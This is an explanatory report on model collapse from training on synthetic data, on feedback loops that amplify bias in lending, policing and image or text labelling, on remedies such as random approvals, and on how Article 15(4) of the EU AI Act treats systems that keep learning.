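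In some tests with a simpler method of estimating distributions, researchers found that adding synthetic data gave a lower error on real data than training on the real data alone. They also found that a suitable amount of synthetic data reduced the error when real data were scarce, but that adding synthetic data increased the error when real data were plentiful.

### A fixed training budget

The results are less reassuring when the pool of data grows but each generation trains on a sample of fixed size. In an October 2024 preprint, Kazdan and colleagues tested this in five settings, including about 20 generations of fine-tuned language models. The error rose faster than under full accumulation but more slowly than under replacement, and they wrote that it "apparently plateaus". In the abstract of the version published at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, they no longer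 mention a plateau and instead describe "slow and gradual rather than explosive degradation". Both descriptions can fit the same curves, since an error that rises slowly enough looks flat over 20 generations.

The change of wording matters because developers appear to work in roughly this way. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026), in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, examined what developers have disclosed about the Llama, GPT and Phi model families. They concluded that developers typically reuse some old data, add newly collected web text and train on a selection from both.

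### When more data stop helping

In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob and colleagues ask whether a larger training set still improves a model when a fixed share of it is synthetic. They study linear regression in which the labels of the synthetic records follow a slightly wrong rule. If the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, and there are many more records than input variables, the expected squared error is approximately

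σ²d/n + p²c²

σ² is the variance of the noise in the labels, d is the number of input variables, n is the total number of records, and p is the synthetic share. c² is the average squared difference between the wrong rule's labels and the correct ones, ignoring noise. The first term shrinks as the training set grows. The second does not depend on n, so it sets a minimum error that falls only if the synthetic share shrinks or the synthetic data improve.

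Suppose a lender uses 100 variables and the synthetic labels are wrong by about as much as ordinary noise, so that c² equals σ². The floor equals the ordinary error at 10,000 records if 10% of them are synthetic, at a million if 1% are, and at 100 million if 0.1% are. Even a tiny synthetic share eventually stops further data from helping, but many developers will never have enough data to notice.

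Dohmatob and colleagues report in their published abstract that a synthetic share of "as little as 1 per 1000" can be enough to cause model collapse. Their preprint gave the figure as 1%. The Nature study did not test a share of 1 in 1,000, although blog posts sometimes credit it with that figure. Its language models were trained on data that kept either none or 10% of the original text.

Dohmatob and colleagues also tested language models. They trained GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, on a set of simple stories and had it write more stories from the same prompts. They then trained new models on mixtures that were 0.1% to 100% synthetic. Even moderate synthetic shares slowed the improvement that normally comes with more data. The researchers expect improvement to stop eventually, or at least to become very slow, but they did not observe a plateau in this experiment. The "1 in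 1,000" figure is therefore a result about regression, and the language-model results are only consistent with it.

When trained only on synthetic data, larger versions of GPT-2, with more layers, did better than smaller ones below about 10 billion tokens and worse above about 30 billion. A larger model has more capacity to learn the errors in its data, which may explain the reversal.

The paper also tests a remedy for regression tasks, in which each new model relabels the synthetic records before the next one trains on the mixture. When half the data was real, adding more data improved the model again, as it normally would. But training on the real half alone still gave a lower error.

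These findings are consistent with the bounded error that Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved for accumulation. In their regression example, the error after 100 generations is 1.63 times that of the first model, so the 99 additional batches of synthetic data have not improved the model. Training on 100 times as many real records would have reduced the error to about a hundredth of its original value.

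### Eight meanings of "model collapse"

Much of the disagreement comes from differing definitions of "model collapse". Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers on the subject and found eight definitions, some of which conflict. Many papers do not state a definition, and some switch between several. The table lists each definition with an example from the experiments and theory.

| Model collapse means that ... | Example |
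|---|---|
| average error rises catastrophically | Unclear, because authors often do not say how large a rise is catastrophic |
| average error rises at all compared with real data alone | StyleGAN2, whose distance from real images doubled and then levelled off |
| average error grows without limit | Linear regression under replacement |
| variance or diversity shrinks towards zero | Normal distributions under replacement |
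| additional data improve the model less than usual | Regression with a fixed synthetic share |
| whole groups of outputs disappear or blend together | Autoencoders that ended up generating a single face |
| rare cases disappear | Autoencoders that stopped generating glasses under accumulation |
| the model generates things that the real data would not contain | The jackrabbits of OPT-125m |

Researchers drew opposite conclusions from the same StyleGAN2 result because they defined collapse differently. Alemohammad and colleagues counted any increase in error as collapse, so they judged that the generator had collapsed. Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw in the same plot that the error had levelled off, and concluded that accumulation had prevented collapse.

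Schaeffer and colleagues make a similar point about OPT-125m. In the 2023 preprint of the Nature study, perplexity first rose, then fell somewhat and settled about 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. This is not a collapse under the definition that requires unlimited growth. Schaeffer and colleagues also think the experiment did not show the loss of tails that the preprint had used to define early collapse, because the later models had started to write unusual text of their own. The result counts as a collapse because that unusual text was wrong.

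Invented facts may do the most harm to a search engine, whereas the loss of rare cases mainly harms minorities and other small groups. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers report a "model collapse profile", which shows how each kind of damage develops.

### How realistic the experiments are

Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that the most alarming results depend on unrealistic conditions, such as discarding existing data after training each model. In practice, training sets have grown, from 1.4 trillion tokens for Meta's first Llama model to 15 trillion for Llama 3, and developers have become better at filtering them. The researchers therefore give more weight to experiments in which data accumulate, and they predict that average error will neither rise catastrophically nor grow without limit. However, they expect models to lose some rare cases and cannot say how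 many or how quickly. They also think synthetic data may change how much models gain from additional data.

They also argue that total collapse would be slow. For a model that copies frequencies exactly, the expected number of generations until only one outcome remains is proportional to the number of records multiplied by the entropy of the original distribution, a measure of its variety. With roughly a quadrillion tokens of public text, they calculate, humanity could train trillions of models before noticing the start of a total collapse. This is reassuring about total collapse but not about the tails of the distribution, because a phrase that occurs only once in the original data has the same 37% chance of disappearing in the first generation as the beekeepers did, however large the dataset is.

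Later papers have accepted some of these points and challenged others. *Context Collapse* (2026) adopts the list of definitions, while *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) notes that the field still has no general definition. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* uses "model collapse" to mean a gradual loss of performance in models that train repeatedly on their own output. This usage could cover several of the eight definitions.

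A more serious challenge is that keeping old data does not guarantee protection against collapse. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends the bound from linear regression to a wider family of models, but the guarantee in *When Models Don’t Collapse* depends on regularity conditions. When they hold, the number of records needed per generation grows only very slowly with the number of generations. The paper also constructs cases where they don't hold and models collapse arbitrarily quickly, even though the same estimation method would find the truth with enough real data. It calls these cases artificial, so they are not a forecast for language models.

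In their 2026 review, Xie and Hu still describe collapse as generally irreversible and near-inevitable without real data. That description fits training that replaces real data with synthetic data, but experiments that add synthetic data to the real data don't support applying it to all training with synthetic data.

Vu and colleagues agree that complete replacement is impractical, but they also object to the common assumption that a model trains only on its own output, since the web contains text from many models. In their theory and their experiments with language models, a model can benefit from other models' text, because another company's output may contain information from private data that the model has never seen. However, the models also come to perform more alike on shared tasks. None of the eight definitions captures this combination well.

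### Deliberate synthetic data in pretraining

Experiments on recursive training usually feed unselected output back into a model, but developers who make synthetic data on purpose choose the prompts, the source material and its share of the training set. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) tested this deliberate use of synthetic data in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, they trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens.

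The researchers used Mistral-7B-Instruct, a model with about 7 billion parameters, to generate three kinds of text: web pages rephrased in a clear, encyclopaedic style, web pages rephrased as questions and answers, and new textbook chapters on topics taken from the web. They mixed each kind with unfiltered text from Common Crawl and measured cross-entropy on WikiText-103 and 14 other collections of English text.

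With large training budgets, models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on rephrased text alone did not give this speedup, and training on textbooks alone gave clearly worse results than training on web text. Models trained on one third textbooks overtook those trained on web text alone after about 20 billion tokens, but models trained on two thirds textbooks stayed behind.

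In a finer search, the best share of rephrased text was about 30%. This figure is approximate because the search tested 20% and 50% but nothing in between. The best share of question-and-answer text, however, was closer to 50% for the smallest models and budgets, and the best share of textbooks was often below 5% at small scales.

Larger generators did not always produce better training data. Text from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was more useful than text from a 3-billion-parameter one, but a 70-billion-parameter model brought no further gain. In the encyclopaedic style, the 70-billion-parameter model's text was consistently worse than the 8-billion-parameter model's. The researchers suggest that how closely a generator follows instructions and how varied its output is may matter more than its size.

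Kang and colleagues also estimated how the models would perform with much more data. They modelled the loss as B/D^β + E, where D is the number of training tokens, B and β are constants fitted to the results, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited data. Curves fitted on runs of up to 100 billion tokens predicted the loss at 200 billion with an average error of 0.41%. When the researchers added model size to the formula, E was lower for every mixture of synthetic and web text than for web text alone. Strong model collapse predicts the opposite, that a fixed share of synthetic data should raise E.

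The two findings probably differ because the studies compared synthetic data with different baselines. In the regression, real records come from the distribution on which the model is tested, so any deviation from it does harm. Kang and colleagues compared synthetic text with unfiltered web pages and tested the models on mostly cleaner collections. A rephrased page keeps much of the original content, which a person may have written, and loses some of the clutter. The textbooks drew on less real material, and Kang and colleagues see patterns of model collapse in those results. They did not test whether carefully filtered web text would have matched the rephrased pages.

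Their study also covers only one round of training on synthetic data. It does not show what would happen if the models trained on 30% rephrased text went on to rephrase the next set of web pages, and so on for ten generations. The researchers looked almost entirely at average loss, and found that the synthetic text used a slightly narrower range of words than the web text.

Another approach is to change how a model learns from a mixture of human and synthetic data. *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs* (Parker, 2026) describes a 2026 study in npj Artificial Intelligence that introduces a method called truncated cross-entropy. Ordinary training keeps reinforcing predictions that a model already makes with high confidence. The new method gives these predictions less weight, so the model learns more from passages that are harder to predict. Since model-written text contains many highly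 predictable passages, this should slow the loss of rare patterns. In the study's experiments, models trained this way tolerated more than 2.3 times the usual share of synthetic data before they showed signs of collapse.

The method usefully delays collapse but does not prevent it. The ratio depends on where the researchers set the threshold for collapse. For example, if models normally collapsed when 10% of their training data was synthetic, the method would raise that limit to about 23%, but the same ratio can't be assumed to hold for another model or another definition of collapse.

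### Whether a production model has collapsed

Commercial language models have continued to improve while AI-written text has spread across the web, so there has been no general collapse so far, at least in the sense of a large drop in overall ability. Microsoft's Phi models are a particularly clear case because their developers deliberately included synthetic textbooks in the pretraining data. According to Kang and colleagues, Phi-4's developers reported benefits for reasoning but acknowledged possible drawbacks, including weaker factual grounding and more invented facts.

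Researchers cannot infer the effect of contamination from the overall improvement in models, because developers also increased computing power, collected more data, improved their filters and changed their training methods during the same years. A model might have improved even more without accidental AI text in its training set, or the text might have made no difference. To find out, a developer would have to train the same large model with and without that text, changing nothing else. This would be expensive, and the detectors needed to separate AI text from human text make mistakes.

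Outsiders cannot easily reconstruct such a comparison from published information. Vu and colleagues document that Meta named the datasets behind the first Llama model, such as Wikipedia and Common Crawl, but described Llama 4's training data only as a mixture of public data, licensed data and information from its own products. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 gave no information about the composition of the model's training data. Outsiders who do not know how much AI text a model was trained on, or which models produced it, cannot link a change in performance to that text.

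The goblin habit in OpenAI's models comes closer to a documented case, because the company found the habit in data it had reused for training. But the reward had first encouraged the habit, and the models did not become less capable overall. The case is evidence that a production system can reinforce a narrow pattern in its own output, but it doesn't show that the system lost the distribution behind its original data.

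General benchmarks could also miss the damage that Schaeffer and colleagues consider most likely. A model may get better at mathematics and programming while it forgets facts about a small town or writes less naturally in a regional dialect. To detect this, developers would have to keep a fixed set of rare cases and test every generation on it. These tests would still miss the effect that Vu and colleagues describe, because a company that tests only its own models cannot tell whether they are becoming more like other developers' models.

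## How a deployed system amplifies bias by learning from its own decisions

A system that makes decisions about people can grow more biased with each retraining even if every record in its training data is real and correct, because its decisions determine which records exist. Suppose a lender trains a model on past loans to predict who will repay, then approves every applicant who scores above a threshold. Two years later, the lender adds these borrowers' repayment records to the training data and retrains the model. Refused applicants have no repayment records to add. If the model overrates beekeepers, some of them default and the next version can correct the error. But if it underrates them, the lender refuses them and never finds out that they would have repaid.

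Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) describes a version in which a decision-maker sees an outcome only after accepting someone. A literature review in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) found the problem in diagnostic testing, child welfare, hiring, policing, financial auditing and content moderation.

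### What a lender's own records hide

*Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (Chien, Roberts and Ustun, 2023) simulated a lender whose first training set contained no successful borrowers from a group that made up 15% of applicants. The first model refused the whole group, and so did every later model, despite repeated data collection and retraining.

The lender would not have seen this in its own performance figures. Chien and colleagues measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random borrower who repays above a random one who defaults. On the data the system had collected, its AUC was 0.811, slightly better than the 0.795 of a system that had started with representative data. On an unbiased sample of all applicants, its AUC was 0.660, compared with 0.756 for the other system.

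A temporary change can have the same effect. In another of their simulations, one adjustment to the approval rule in the first period shut the group out in every later period. Recording errors can also shut a group out. Suppose 70% of a group would repay, but the records wrongly show 40% of the repayments as defaults. The apparent repayment rate is then 42%, and a model that approves only applicants who are more likely than not to repay will refuse the entire group.

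Some of these applicants would have defaulted, so a refusal is not necessarily a mistake, but the lender cannot tell which ones would have. An applicant refused for having no credit history also cannot build one, a problem that Chien and colleagues say affects about 26 million people in the United States.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves with a simple example that there is no limit to how much this process can amplify bias. In lending terms, every applicant would repay. Nine in ten belong to group A and the rest to group B. The model has one non-negative parameter, which lowers A's score by as much as it raises B's. If the lender knew all outcomes, retraining would set the parameter to zero and everyone would get a loan. But if the parameter starts even slightly above zero, the lender approves only group B. All of them repay, so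 retraining raises the parameter to its maximum, and 90% of applicants remain excluded even though they would repay.

### The urn model of predictive policing

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to recommend where to send patrols. Officers find crime mostly where they are, and their findings become new records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this loop as drawing coloured balls from an urn.

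Each ball is a crime record, red for district A and black for district B. Every day, the police draw a ball at random, patrol the district of that colour and put the ball back. If they find a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour. A district with 60% of the records therefore gets a patrol on 60% of days, on average.

If both districts have the same crime rate, this can't be learned from the urn, because the share of red balls settles at a random value whose probabilities depend on the starting records. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share from 0% to 100% is equally likely.

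Now suppose a patrol finds a crime with a probability of 10% in A and 11% in B. If x is B's share of the existing records, the probability that the next record comes from B is

0.11x / (0.11x + 0.10(1 − x))

This is 52.4% at x = 50% and 90.8% at x = 90%. B's share of the new records is always slightly higher than its share of the old ones, so its overall share tends to rise until it reaches 100%. Ensign and colleagues prove that this happens with probability one, so a difference of one crime per hundred visits eventually sends all the patrols to B.

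However, the long-run result can take a very long time to appear. If the police start with many records, split evenly, and keep them all, B's records would have to grow to about 31 billion times their starting number before B typically had 90% of the total. A larger difference in crime rates speeds this up, and so does discarding old records, because new ones then count for more.

Both conditions held in a simulation based on drug crime in Oakland, California. Ensign and colleagues used the two areas with the most recorded incidents. The first had 609 recorded incidents and an estimated 3.69 true incidents a day, and the second had 379 and an estimated 2.82. Each record had a 1% chance of being removed after each round. Over 1,000 simulated days, the urn model converged on sending every patrol to the first area, although allocating patrols in proportion to crime would have sent it only 56.7%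 of them.

Crimes that residents report do not depend on where the police patrol, so they weaken the loop. With equal weight on reported and discovered crimes, the paper's formula gives the first area a long-run share of about 60%, which is still too high but much closer to the truth. This estimate assumes that residents everywhere report crime in proportion to how much there is.

The proposed correction discards some of the discovered crimes. After finding one, the police draw a second ball and add the new record only if the two colours differ. If A gets 90% of patrols, the police keep only 10% of their discoveries there and 90% of those in B. If the two areas have equal crime rates, they then contribute equally to the records, since 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9. In general, the records come to reflect the true ratio of crime rates. However, the police discard 82% of what they find in this example.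 They could instead keep every record and weight it in inverse proportion to how often they patrol the area.

Ensign and colleagues also applied the correction to PredPol, a commercial system, by filtering its input without changing its internals. In 300 simulated one-year runs, the uncorrected system's allocations varied widely and missed the true ratio, while the corrected system's allocations fluctuated noisily around it.

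The correction works only if officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go. If they search people more often in one district, the extra findings remain in the data. The correction also requires some patrols in every district, because no weight can replace the missing data on an area that the police never visit, or on applicants whom a lender always refuses.

### Simulations by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights

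The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Bias in Algorithms* (2022) tested similar loops in fictitious cities. It assumed that the police record only a third of crimes and that a patrol makes detection five times as likely.

In the first simulation, two districts had equal crime rates, but one started with 20% of patrols and the other with 80%. When the police followed the recorded proportions, the split stayed at 20 to 80. When a naive Bayes classifier, a basic machine learning model, made the predictions, the second district had all the patrols after about 40 weeks. Even with equal crime and an equal starting split, random variation in the records eventually led the classifier to send every patrol to one district. Each district ended up with all the patrols in five of ten runs, after anywhere from 75 to more than 400 weeks.

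Equal reporting rates in both districts made runaway loops less likely. But when true crime rates were similar and residents of one district reported more than twice the share of crimes that residents of the other did, most patrols could go to the district with less crime.

The second simulation used 25 neighbourhoods and a model like PredPol's, and sent most patrols to the five neighbourhoods with the highest predictions. All 25 had the same true crime rate, but the historical records for five of them showed about 50% more crime. After a simulated year, predictions had risen for those five and fallen for the others. Cleaning the historical data at the start is not enough to prevent this, because even with accurate initial records the model came to overestimate crime in the areas it ranked highest.

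Limiting extreme predictions had some success in simulations, and the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights recommends combining such limits with higher reporting rates and the correction by Ensign and colleagues. The simulations were fully automated, whereas real police forces can question a recommendation. They show how easily a feedback loop can form, but don't measure how often this has happened in practice. The agency expects the same problem in credit scoring, and stresses the need for a "clean" source of fresh data that the model's predictions have not influenced.

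### Predictions that change the outcome

In the lending and policing examples, the true repayment and crime rates stay the same and only the records become unrepresentative, which is selection bias. A prediction can also cause distribution shift, a change in the population itself, by influencing the outcome it predicts. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* calls these two effects the most common problems in feedback loops.

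*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) points out that a bank's prediction of default risk determines a client's interest rate, which changes the client's finances. Suppose borrowers have a 10% risk of default at the lowest interest rate, and each percentage point of predicted risk raises the rate enough to add half a point of actual risk. A prediction of 10% then leads to an actual default rate of 15%. The retrained model predicts 15%, which leads to 17.5%. With further retraining, the predicted and actual rates converge to 20%.

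Juan Carlos Perdomo and colleagues developed the general theory of such loops, called performative prediction. It describes retraining as a series of steps in which each model is the best fit to the data that its predecessor brought about. According to Valdrighi and colleagues, who restate the theory, the series converges on a stable model if

εβ/γ < 1

Here ε measures how far the data shift when the model changes, and β measures how strongly a shift in the data changes the slope of the loss that training minimises. γ measures how sharply that loss curves. In the loan example, with squared error as the loss, ε is 0.5 and β/γ is 1, so the condition holds. The loop converges to 20% wherever it starts, so an initial prejudice would fade.

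A stable model can still cause harm. At 20%, the bank's predictions are perfectly accurate, but its borrowers default twice as often as they would at the lowest rate. A provider that checks only accuracy would miss the higher default rate. Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that accurate predictions are always achievable, however they influence the data, but adds that they are often undesirable.

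In medicine, the purpose of a prediction may be to change the outcome. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that doctors use a predicted risk of disease to prevent the disease. If retraining does not account for the treatment, the model may learn to predict a low risk for the patients who needed help most.

The convergence result assumes that the developer sees everyone's outcomes. A lender's decisions change borrowers' finances, and the lender cannot see whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Valdrighi and colleagues show that convergence is no longer guaranteed when both conditions hold.

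### Training on a model's own labels

Bias can also grow when a model's predictions become the labels for its successor. The main example in *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) is a program that tags photographs. Some users post photos with its suggested tags, and the developer later collects these tagged photos as training data.

Suppose two thirds of the female healthcare workers in the training photos are nurses, one third are doctors, and nothing in a new photo distinguishes the nurses from the doctors. A model that always picks the likelier label will tag every woman as a nurse. A model that picks labels at random in the proportions it has learned will tag two thirds as nurses. The second model makes more individual mistakes but leaves the overall proportion unchanged. Taori and Hashimoto call a training method consistently calibrated if the bias in the resulting model's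 labels differs from the bias in its training data by no more than a small amount, δ.

Each round adds m records with human labels and k with model labels to the existing data. In the long run, the training data deviate from the human labels by some amount b, and the model by at most b + δ. Since only a fraction k/(m + k) of the new records carries that larger deviation, b settles where b = (b + δ)k/(m + k), or b = δk/m. The model's own deviation is therefore at most

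δ(m + k)/m

The limit is 2δ if people supply half the new labels and 5δ if they supply a fifth. If they supply none, there is no limit. The loop stays stable if the model closely reproduces the proportions in its data and people keep supplying a fixed share of new labels. The proof also assumes that the calibration error does not grow with the dataset and that the model does not influence which photos people take.

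In an image experiment where half the pictures showed dogs, the initial error was small. After 90 rounds in which the model supplied 80% of the labels, the share of pictures it labelled as dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points. Overall accuracy had improved because the dataset had grown.

A second experiment used photos of activities such as cooking, in which 70% of the labels were female. The first model already predicted female 90% of the time. With δ at about 20 points, the limit of 2δ would allow more than 100%, so the theory did not rule out any amount of amplification. After 16 rounds, the model predicted female 97% of the time when 80% of the labels came from the model, and 95% when half did. In activities where men had been the majority, it increasingly predicted male.

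Taori and Hashimoto found the same contrast in text from GPT-2. They counted quotation marks as a sign of repetition. With a method close to random sampling, the average number per text rose from 0.4 to 0.6 over 13 rounds. With beam search, which favours the most probable text, it rose from 2.5 to 5.7 and exceeded the theoretical limit.

### Gender bias in recursively trained language models

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested whether language models become more biased when they train on their own text. They used Bias in Bios, a collection of short human-written biographies labeled by gender and profession. They took 27,752 of these biographies, about 2 million tokens, with equal numbers from each of 28 professions. They did not balance the genders within professions, so the models could still learn, for example, that most nurses are women.

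They first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on the human biographies. It then wrote a synthetic set in one of two ways. It either continued the first 30 tokens of each real biography, which left about half the text human-written, or wrote new biographies after seeing three real examples. There were five rounds in each of two feedback regimes:

- In recursive contamination, the same model kept training on each new set of its own biographies.
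- In iterative regeneration, the latest model wrote the next set, but training restarted from the same earlier model each time.

Both regimes discarded the previous synthetic set, so this was replacement, not accumulation. A comparison model trained repeatedly on the human biographies alone.

The researchers measured bias mainly on about 19,600 human-written biographies that they had held back. The model chose each person's profession from two options. For each profession, the researchers subtracted the share of women the model classified correctly from the share of men it classified correctly. They combined the 28 differences into a root mean square, a kind of average that gives large differences more weight. The table shows this gap in percentage points, where zero would mean the model was equally accurate for men and women in every profession.

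| Training | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human biographies only | 13.2 | 12.6 | 11.3 | 12.4 | 12.6 | – |
| Recursive, continued openings | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Recursive, three examples | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 |
| Iterative, continued openings | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Iterative, three examples | 13.2 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |

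Synthetic text widened the gap in all four settings, while human text did not. In the recursive runs with continued openings, the model at first recognised female nurses 9 percentage points more often than male nurses, and by the end 43 points more often. The gap in favour of male attorneys grew from 21 points to 49. For other professions the gap fluctuated, and for rappers it shrank.

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before a model's general quality declines. The first round supports this, since the gap rose by 2.7 to 4.3 points while the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by at most 1.6 points from 42.1%. Later rounds are harder to interpret. In the recursive runs, MMLU eventually fell to 32.1% with continued openings and to 24.6%, about the level of guessing, with three examples. But it also fell to 34.6% in the model given only human biographies, so much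 of the decline probably comes from repeated training on one narrow kind of text.

The paper also cites a fall in perplexity, from 16.1 to 10.6 in the recursive runs with continued openings, as a sign that ordinary measures miss the problem. But the researchers calculated perplexity on each round's own training data, so the fall shows that the synthetic biographies became easier to predict, as one would expect if their distribution was losing its tails. It does not show that the model became better at predicting human text.

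The other bias measures gave conflicting results. The score on SoFA, a test of how strongly a model associates stereotypes with gender, doubled from 0.51 to 1.02 in the same runs. On CrowS-Pairs, which consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences, the model preferred the stereotypical sentence 57.8% of the time at the start, 61.3% after one round and 55.6% after five. A third measure, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to men's and women's biographies, changed almost as much with human text as with synthetic text.

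In the recursive runs with three examples, the gap returned almost to its starting value, but accuracy at choosing professions had dropped from 80% to 72%. Relying on the gap alone can therefore be misleading, because a model that gets worse for everyone can appear fairer. The study is good evidence that synthetic text can amplify gender bias early, at least in one small model and one kind of text, but weak evidence that the bias increases steadily from round to round.

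### Deciding a random share of cases

The most direct remedy for selective labels is to accept or review a small random share of cases regardless of their score. A lender might randomly approve 2% of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. Their repayments show how the refused group would have behaved, and each of these loans counts 50 times in training because it represents 50 applicants in that group. This is the same weighting that corrects the urn, and it works because every applicant now has some chance of approval.

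If the lender refuses 10,000 people a year, it makes 200 random loans. If 30% of them default at an average loss of €5,000, the lender loses €300,000 before counting interest on the loans that are repaid. A group that makes up 15% of the refused applicants would receive about 30 loans, enough to estimate its repayment rate to within roughly 16 percentage points. If only ten beekeepers were refused, probably none of them would receive a loan. To learn about small groups, the lender would have to sample them at a higher rate and give their loans proportionally less weight.

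The ethical objection is that the lender experiments on people. Someone approved at random may default and be left with debts and a worse credit record. Chien and colleagues give similar examples from hiring and medicine, where random acceptance can lead to insecure jobs and unnecessary tests. Random approval also treats two identical applicants differently for no reason that either could accept as relevant. But refusing a whole group on an untested assumption harms people too, and nobody measures that harm. The objection seems strongest where approval itself can do harm, as with a loan that the borrower cannot afford. It is much weaker where a random check takes only staff time, such as a second look at a few cases that a fraud filter has cleared or a few CVs that a program has ranked low.

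Sometimes data from an independent source can replace random decisions. Several countries survey random samples of residents about crimes they have experienced, including ones they never reported. These surveys provide evidence about crime in areas with few patrols, without officers having to go there.

Lenders also use "reject inference", which fills in the missing outcomes of refused applicants with estimates, as *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) explains. This puts nobody at risk, but it depends on extrapolation from the people whom the lender approved. Valdrighi and colleagues propose a more cautious version, in which the lender sets a lower and an upper limit on each refused applicant's probability of repaying and trains the model for the worst case within that range. The result stays within a bounded distance of what full information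 would give, and the bound tightens as the ranges narrow. In their lending simulation, the method's results were close to those of training with everyone's outcomes. But if the lender knows nothing about a group, the range runs from 0% to 100% and the bound guarantees little.

Another option is recourse, which means telling refused applicants what they could change to get approval. In simulations by Chien and colleagues, recourse worked best when the changes made repayment more likely. Otherwise, applicants may learn to satisfy the model without becoming better borrowers. When the lender does not know which changes improve repayment, Chien and colleagues recommend combining recourse with random approvals.

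Selective labels also make these remedies hard to evaluate on old data. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) compares a CV-screening algorithm that deliberately explores with ordinary machine learning and with a firm's existing practice. The ideal test would have assigned the screening methods at random, but the study had only past records, which contained no interview results for applicants the firm had never interviewed.

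## What Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act requires, and of whom

Article 15(4) requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient to errors and faults. Under its last sentence, providers of systems that "continue to learn" after release must develop them to "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that possibly biased outputs influence the input for future operations. Providers must also address any such feedback loops with "appropriate mitigation measures". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the July 2026 reform left this sentence unchanged.

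The duty falls on the provider, which must ensure under Article 16 that its system complies. A bank that builds a credit-scoring system for its own use is also a provider, because first supplying a system for one's own use counts as "putting into service" under the Act. An employer that only uses a purchased CV-ranking program is a deployer, so Article 15(4) does not bind it. But if the employer retrains the program on its own hiring decisions, and the original provider had not planned for this, the retraining may be a substantial modification. If it is, the employer takes on the provider's duties under Article 25.

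The paragraph numbers in Article 15 have changed, which can make older commentary confusing. The European Commission's 2021 proposal covered feedback loops in Article 15(3) and only required developers to address the resulting bias with appropriate mitigation measures. Legislators later added the duty to eliminate or reduce the risk. They also inserted a paragraph on benchmarks, which moved robustness from paragraph 3 to 4 and cybersecurity from 4 to 5, so some sources still call the cybersecurity paragraph 15(4). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* uses the current numbering.

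Articles 15(4) and 15(5) cover different causes of similar damage. Article 15(5) covers data poisoning, such as an outsider planting false records in a lender's training data, while Article 15(4) applies if the lender's own refusals distort the data. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck observe that systems must be "as resilient as possible" to accidental faults but only "resilient" to attacks. They suggest the stricter wording reflects the provider's greater control over accidents.

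### Systems outside the high-risk categories

Article 15(4) applies only to high-risk systems, so many feedback loops fall outside it. High-risk systems are either products or safety components covered by certain EU product laws, such as those on medical devices, or systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring. The article does not cover, for example, a film recommender that narrows its users' tastes and then learns from what they watch.

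Annex III also covers several uses in law enforcement, but those entries concern assessments of individual people, such as their risk of reoffending. A program like PredPol, which ranks places, is arguably not on the list. If it isn't, the sentence on feedback loops in Article 15(4) would not apply to the patrol loop, one of the best-studied examples in the research literature, even though the sentence seems to describe it.

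Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before release from the Act, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. A developer may therefore train ten generations of a model on their own output in a laboratory without breaching Article 15, but the system it releases has to comply.

### Periodic retraining and online learning

The Act does not define "continue to learn". Nolte, Rateike and Finck interpret the phrase as online learning, in which a model continuously updates its parameters as new data arrive, as opposed to offline learning, in which a model trains on a fixed dataset all at once. Many commercial systems fit neither description well. A provider might collect recruiters' decisions for three months, retrain its CV-ranking program on them and install the result. Each training run uses a fixed dataset, but the program keeps changing over the years in response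 to its own recommendations.

The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, support the narrow reading, though they are not strictly binding. Recital 12 associates adaptiveness with self-learning that lets a system change while in use, and Recital 128 describes continued learning as a system automatically adapting how it carries out its functions (European Parliament and Council, 2024). On this reading, a version that engineers train, test and release is an ordinary product update.

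The argument for applying Article 15(4) to periodic retraining is that the text mentions neither online learning nor automatic updates, and that a feedback loop can form without frequent updates. A lender that retrains its model every two years can shut out a group of applicants just as one that retrains nightly can. If only continuous updates counted, a provider could also avoid the duty by saving the same data for a weekly update.

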